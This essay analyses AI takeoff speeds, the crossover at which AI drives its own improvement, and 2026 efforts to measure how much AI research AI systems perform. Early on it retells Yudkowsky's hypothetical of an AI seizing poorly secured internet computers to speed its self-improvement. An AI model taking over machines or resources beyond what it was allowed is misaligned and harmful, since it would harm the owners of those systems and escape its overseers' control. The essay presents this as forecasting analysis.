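In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that if AI does take over the work of improving AI, the change would be abrupt. Until now, human brains have improved technology while hardly changing themselves. Once an AI improves itself, either each gain leads to a smaller one and progress peters out, or the gains build on each other and the AI improves very quickly, which he calls "FOOM". A takeoff slow enough for people to follow would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. Yudkowsky calls this narrow range the "soft takeoff keyhole" and thinks an AI is unlikely to fall within it.

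A commenter asked how he could rule out a six-month takeoff when he admitted that he couldn't predict the trajectory. He replied that these are different problems, just as we can estimate the size of the region an asteroid must pass through to hit the Earth without knowing exactly where the asteroid will go. That answer is fair if the keyhole is small, but the keyhole doesn't seem small. With a returns exponent of 1.1, the explosion in the earlier example took about 30 years. With an exponent of 0.9, capability eventually grows as the tenth power of time, so growth doesn't peter out.

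Yudkowsky's account of how a slow system might suddenly speed up is more persuasive. He imagines an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make its planned changes. It then takes over poorly secured computers across the internet, or finds a legal way to rent more. Even if 10,000 times the computing power makes it only ten times as fast, the changes take five years instead of fifty, and every later improvement runs on all the new machines. He compares this to a pile of uranium, which can go critical when somebody adds more, although each atom behaves as it did before.

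Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the best-known case for a gradual transition in the 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which he and Yudkowsky discussed in 2021. His main point about self-improvement is that AI will be mediocre at it before any AI is great at it. If a very powerful AI is worth building, somebody will probably have made a lot of money from a slightly worse one six months earlier. Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He calls this slow only by comparison, since it is still very fast by historical standards.

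Yudkowsky answered with an analogy to nuclear physics. A chain reaction dies out if each fission causes 0.999 others on average, but grows without limit if each causes 1.001, so a tiny difference in the mechanism can greatly change the result. After 10,000 generations, the first reaction has almost vanished and the second is about 22,000 times as strong. But neutron generations last a tiny fraction of a second. If each round of AI development took three months, a system improving by a factor of 1.001 per round would need 173 years to double. Developers would try to raise that factor, and how abrupt the change is would depend on how fast they raised it and how long each round took, neither of which can be estimated from the analogy.

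Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about what the difference between chimpanzees and humans implies for AI. Yudkowsky thinks this small biological difference shows that a few changes to a mind can enormously increase what it can do. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimps for building technology, whereas AI developers aim for useful systems all along and will adopt partial versions of any valuable ability as early as they can. Yudkowsky grants that AI could develop differently, but sees no reason to expect smooth progress by default.

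Christiano has the stronger argument about the crossover itself. In another exchange, he and Yudkowsky discuss Christiano's claim that when AI takes over its own improvement from people, it will at first improve at about the pace that people had set. This follows almost directly from the definition. At the crossover the AI contributes as much as everyone else, so it has at most doubled the total effort. Any explosive improvement has to come afterwards, or from a sudden jump in computing power that takes the system well past the crossover at once. Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

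Events so far fit his order. AI has been useful in AI research for more than a year while still needing a lot of human help, whereas Yudkowsky suggested that the mediocre stage might last a month or even an hour. Yudkowsky could reply that today's systems lack the deep generality he had in mind, so that stage hasn't begun.

### Two views from 2026

Chan and 21 co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, think that software alone could drive an intelligence explosion. After full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the AI research workforce a hundredfold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. They cite estimates of the returns to research which imply that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full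 automation, if those returns held up and no other bottleneck appeared.

The second condition is demanding because developers need computers for experiments as well as for running AI researchers. If the experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. Software alone might be enough if small experiments are a good enough guide to large systems, but Chan and colleagues say nobody has the data to settle this. Training runs can also take three months or more, and some tasks may be hard to automate. Chan and colleagues judge that AI's contribution to research productivity has not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but is probably getting close.

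In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the language-model researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to their own development but expects progress to look more linear than exponential. He argues that agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers balance many goals and make many ideas work together. In his view, over 90 percent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance. People also have to decide which projects get the expensive computers, and he expects them to argue about it.

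Lambert's most important objection is that each additional AI researcher helps less than the one before. One person can get a lot out of three or four agents, but few people can think of useful work for 30 or 40 every day, and hardly anyone could manage 300. Lambert expects AI managers to have the same problem, because copies of similar models tend to come up with similar ideas. He compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that limits how much a task can be sped up when only part of it can be divided. If a tenth of a project has to happen step by step, no number of agents can make the whole project more than ten times as fast.

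This matters for the hardware overhang because a million copies that keep repeating each other's work may contribute far less than a million researchers would. But a tenfold speed-up would still be enormous, and Lambert doesn't estimate how much of AI research is indivisible. He also assumes human intuition will remain the final bottleneck. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI already predicts better than experts which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking. But they also note that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI can finish in hours or days.

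### What AI researchers expect

People who build these systems are divided too. Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and 25 accepted. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were at universities, and five were at other companies or nonprofits. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each.

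Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 expressed some skepticism about explosive growth because of technical constraints. At least 11 of those 16 must also be among the 20 who named automated research as a top risk. Eleven people mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI, much as Lambert does.

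The skeptics were more often academics. Company researchers said their colleagues discussed self-improvement regularly and their leaders encouraged it, while one academic said that raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Working near the best systems may give company researchers better evidence, but people who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join those companies. Company researchers also disagree with each other along the same lines as Yudkowsky and Christiano. One expected a threshold at which models could judge their own answers well enough that human time would no longer be a constraint. Another thought people wrongly treated self-improvement as all or nothing when it was already happening gradually.

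These numbers don't measure how common each view is in the field, because Field and colleagues did not choose people at random and found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations. One researcher developed all the categories for the answers, and the AI model Claude sorted the transcripts for some of the results. The interviews also took place before AI wrote most of the code at the leading companies.

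The 16 skeptics may not all have been doubting the same thing, because the question combined two claims. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as exponential growth in AI capabilities that eventually sustains itself without human intervention. A researcher who expected AI to do all the work at a steady pace would have to reject that, and so would one who expected rapid acceleration with people still involved.

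## Measuring how much of AI development is done by AI

To show that a system had passed the crossover, someone would have to measure its effort and everyone else's in the same unit, but no such unit exists. AI companies publish figures on code, working time and the speed of progress, but these figures leave out most outside work, such as chip design. At best, they compare the AI's work with that of its developers.

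### Code and labor

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before the coding agent Claude Code came out as a research preview in February 2025. The 80 percent figure may be too low, because Anthropic cannot trace all of Claude's code and people did not write all of the remaining code by hand. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

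*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI generates 50 percent of new code at Google. That figure covers the whole company, so we can infer little from it about research at Google DeepMind.

Optimization power weights effort by quality and counts only effort that improves the system, so AI's share of code doesn't measure its share of optimization power. One line that fixes a bug in a training run can contribute more than ten thousand lines of an internal tool, and a researcher who decides which model to train next may write no code at all. When code takes less effort to produce, people also use it for less important things. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. Anthropic gives it as an example of work that people would otherwise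 not have done, so counting it as four years of top-priority research would be a mistake.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considers what the eightfold figure implies about researchers' productivity. If every project needs a fixed amount of work besides coding, that work limits how much code people can produce, however fast they code. A commenter on Kwa's post calculates that if this other work used to take half of people's time, they could at most double their code output. By the same reasoning, an eightfold rise would mean coding had taken at least seven-eighths of their time, which is hard to believe of researchers. More likely, people now write more code for each useful result, or AI has sped up the rest of their work too.

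In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents did three days of labor for every day its human researchers worked, according to Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026). At face value, that means AI was doing 75 percent of the work. But if an average human day was worth more than three agent days, people were still contributing more optimization power. This is quite possible, because OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) explains that people at the company still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. By November, agents were finishing 46 percent of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers presumably delegate the tasks they think an agent can do, so the success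 rate on all their work would be lower.

In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which excludes the extra clean-up work. Anthropic still expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) considered an earlier Anthropic staff survey weak evidence because of the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

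### Deciding what to try

If a few good decisions can outweigh a lot of code, AI's skill at making them matters a great deal. Anthropic tested this skill on 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher was about to take a wrong turn. It showed Claude only the work up to that moment and asked what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the answer with what the researcher had done. This copy judged Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model of November 2025.

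Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had taken a wrong turn, which made the researcher easier to beat. In another 127 moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. If both rates held in general, Claude would beat the researcher on most decisions only if the researcher took a wrong turn more than two-thirds of the time.

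*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI models choose experiments, separately from how well they code. The model describes an experiment in words, a fixed coding agent runs it and reports the results, and the model decides what to try next. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on one chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, with at least two on each of the eight tasks, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each.

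Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as these experts (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37), which means it needed less than half as much computing to reach the same score. An attempt cost an average of $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

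This is better evidence about optimization power than any count of code, because choosing experiments takes judgment and the scores depend on how the experiments turned out. However, the models were given both the problem and a clear measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld that measure on four tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' level to 0.54 times. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts had been given the measure. Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for new ideas and found only components that already existed in the literature. They found nothing new in the human submissions either, so this is not evidence that people still supply the inventions.

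Choosing which problem to work on is a separate skill. Anthropic tested it in August 2026 with TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers about which proposal was better 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Anthropic estimates that another human researcher would agree with them 77 percent of the time.

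Epoch AI tested models on its own work, such as planning research projects and graphic design. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models scored 65 percent on average in October. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, but none of the six models tested met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason for caution about Anthropic's test, where Claude was the judge.

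These tasks resemble a real job more than TasteVal's do, though Epoch studies AI rather than building it. Epoch's result doesn't rule out the crossover, since running many copies of a system can make up for its lack of skill.

### The speed of progress

Another approach is to estimate how much slower progress would be without AI. At Bostrom's crossover, the AI doubles the total effort. If progress is proportional to effort, a system has reached the crossover when its development is twice as fast as it would be with people alone.

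Anthropic may be close to that. In August 2026 it reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR read the private version of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

In an eleven-week assessment at Anthropic, METR interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR guessed AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth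 in training compute does not explain the change. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

AI can account for 80 percent of the acceleration in progress but a smaller share of the progress itself. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, then without AI the pace would fall from 2 to 1.2, a loss of 40 percent. If the pace rose only to 1.3, the loss would be 18 percent, and if it rose to 3, the loss would be 53 percent. METR's uncertainty therefore includes losses above and below 50 percent. The true loss is probably somewhat larger than these calculations give, since AI was already helping before October 2025.

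The 40 percent is well below the 75 percent that a fourfold gain in staff output would imply. One reason may be that a company speeds up less than its employees do. Anthropic reports that people now have trouble reviewing code as fast as Claude produces it, and that staff have far more ideas than the company can pursue.

Measures of how fast AI is improving also need a separate estimate of how much of the improvement is due to AI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses one such measure, based on how well a model can compress text after its first stage of training. Better ideas, more computers or AI systems doing research could all produce the same improvement in that measure.

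### Dividing the credit

Bostrom adds up the contributions of people and AI, but each may need the other. Suppose people alone would produce 1 unit of progress a month, AI alone would produce 0, and the two together produce 4, a fourfold gain that matches the median answer in Anthropic's poll. Removing the AI would reduce output from 4 to 1, a loss of 75 percent, so the AI seems to be far past the crossover. But removing the people would reduce output to 0, a loss of 100 percent. The two losses add up to 175 percent, so they cannot both be shares of the same total.

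The Shapley value, a method from game theory, does give shares that add up. It looks at every order in which the parties could join and averages what each one adds:

| Order of joining | People add | AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| People first, then AI | 1 | 3 |
| AI first, then people | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The AI gets credit for 1.5 of the 4 units, or 37.5 percent, which is below the crossover. The two methods use the same facts but divide the credit differently for the 3 units that neither party could have produced alone. Bostrom's sum has no term for those units.

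More generally, if people alone produce $h$, AI alone produces $a$ and both together produce $t$, the AI's Shapley share is

$$\frac{(t-h)+a}{2t}$$

The AI's share is more than half only if $a > h$, so an AI that can do nothing by itself never gets more than half the credit. Even if it made people a hundred times as productive, its share would be 49.5 percent.

The right method depends on the question. The loss from removing the AI is the right number for a company that wants to know what would happen if it switched off its agents. The Shapley value is a convention for sharing credit fairly. Bostrom's argument about feedback depends on how much faster progress becomes when the AI gets slightly better, which the figures 1, 0 and 4 do not measure.

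### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Ajeya Cotra, who is known for her forecasts of AI progress, defines three milestones on the blog Planned Obsolescence by what would happen if people or AIs were removed from a field, rather than by how much credit each deserves. AI reaches adequacy when it can first make some progress without any humans. It reaches parity when removing the AIs would first slow progress more than removing all the humans would. It reaches supremacy when removing the humans would increase productivity, as in chess, where a human partner makes the computer play worse.

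She uses farming to show why the losses need not add up to 100 percent. Without machines, yields would probably fall by well over 90 percent, but without people they would fall by 100 percent, because tractors cannot farm alone. Farm machinery has therefore not even reached adequacy, although most of the harvest depends on it.

Parity comes closest to the crossover. When contributions add up, parity and the crossover are the same. When they don't, AI reaches parity when it alone would produce more than people alone, which is also when its Shapley share passes one half. But parity concerns a whole field, while Bostrom compares one system with the people who work on it. Cotra also expects people to remain better at many important subtasks when AI first reaches parity, so AI could reach parity without meeting Bostrom's condition about all significant dimensions.

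Her definition of full automation is somewhat stricter than parity. Firing all the technical staff at the leading AI company would have to slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25 percent, a threshold she calls "pretty arbitrary". Unlike supremacy, full automation still leaves room for people to be useful.

Cotra thinks AI has probably not reached adequacy in AI research, though she wouldn't be shocked to learn that it had. If agents had to carry on alone, she would expect them to get stuck and progress to stop within weeks. She expects adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. On this view, the crossover is still some years away, even though AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic.

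Her claim is hard to check, because nobody would hand research over to agents that might be barely adequate. The result would also depend on the length of the test, since agents that get stuck after three weeks would look quite capable in a three-day test.

The nearest thing to such a test is an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026. Anthropic had Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

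### Better measures

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and how well people oversee it. The most useful one for the crossover is a controlled comparison of people alone, AI alone and mixed teams on the same tasks, which would supply the three numbers in the example above. The comparison would be expensive, and its results would depend on the skill of the people and the choice of tasks, because short, well-defined tasks favor AI and ambiguous projects favor teams that include people.

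Several of their other measures also bear on the question, but each leaves something out:

| Measure | What it could show | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI shapes the choices that matter most | Researchers have to judge its importance, and may understate it |
| Researchers' use of time | Whether people have moved from doing research to directing and checking AI | An hour of thought can be worth far more than an hour of review |
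| Number of researchers | Whether companies need fewer people | People may become more valuable until AI can do everything |
| Use of computing power | How much goes to running AI workers | More computing need not mean more progress |
| Computing as a share of research spending | Whether companies are replacing salaries with machines | Cost differs from contribution |
| Actions AI may take without approval | How independently AI works | Permission to act is not evidence of useful work |
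| Computing needed for a given result | How fast efficiency is improving | People, AI or larger training runs could be the cause |

Spending could be an especially misleading measure of AI's share of the work. At TasteVal's prices, a company that paid for one attempt by Opus 5.5 and one by an expert would spend only 3 percent of the total on the AI, although the AI did at least as well.

The measure of high-stakes decisions would fill the largest gap in the current figures, but it is among the least likely to become public because it would reveal a company's strategy. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic began publishing its estimate of how much AI research is done by AI, along with measures of oversight and of how it uses its computers. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such numbers.

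Applying Bostrom's condition about all significant dimensions requires a list of those dimensions. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) could supply much of that list. O\*NET is a database that describes the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs, but its entries for computer scientists are too vague to use here. Epoch therefore divided the work of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run for problems. It rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction, and at 4, it does most of the task while a person supervises.

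Such ratings could show that AI was far behind on some essential task even though it did most of the work overall. An average of the ratings would be much less informative, because deciding whether to scale up a new training method matters more than writing a summary of the results. Epoch also says that its ratings are subjective. The list covers only work inside an AI company, so testing the whole condition would require adding chip design. If future systems improve AI in ways that look nothing like human research, as Epoch thinks possible, a list of today's tasks would miss that work.
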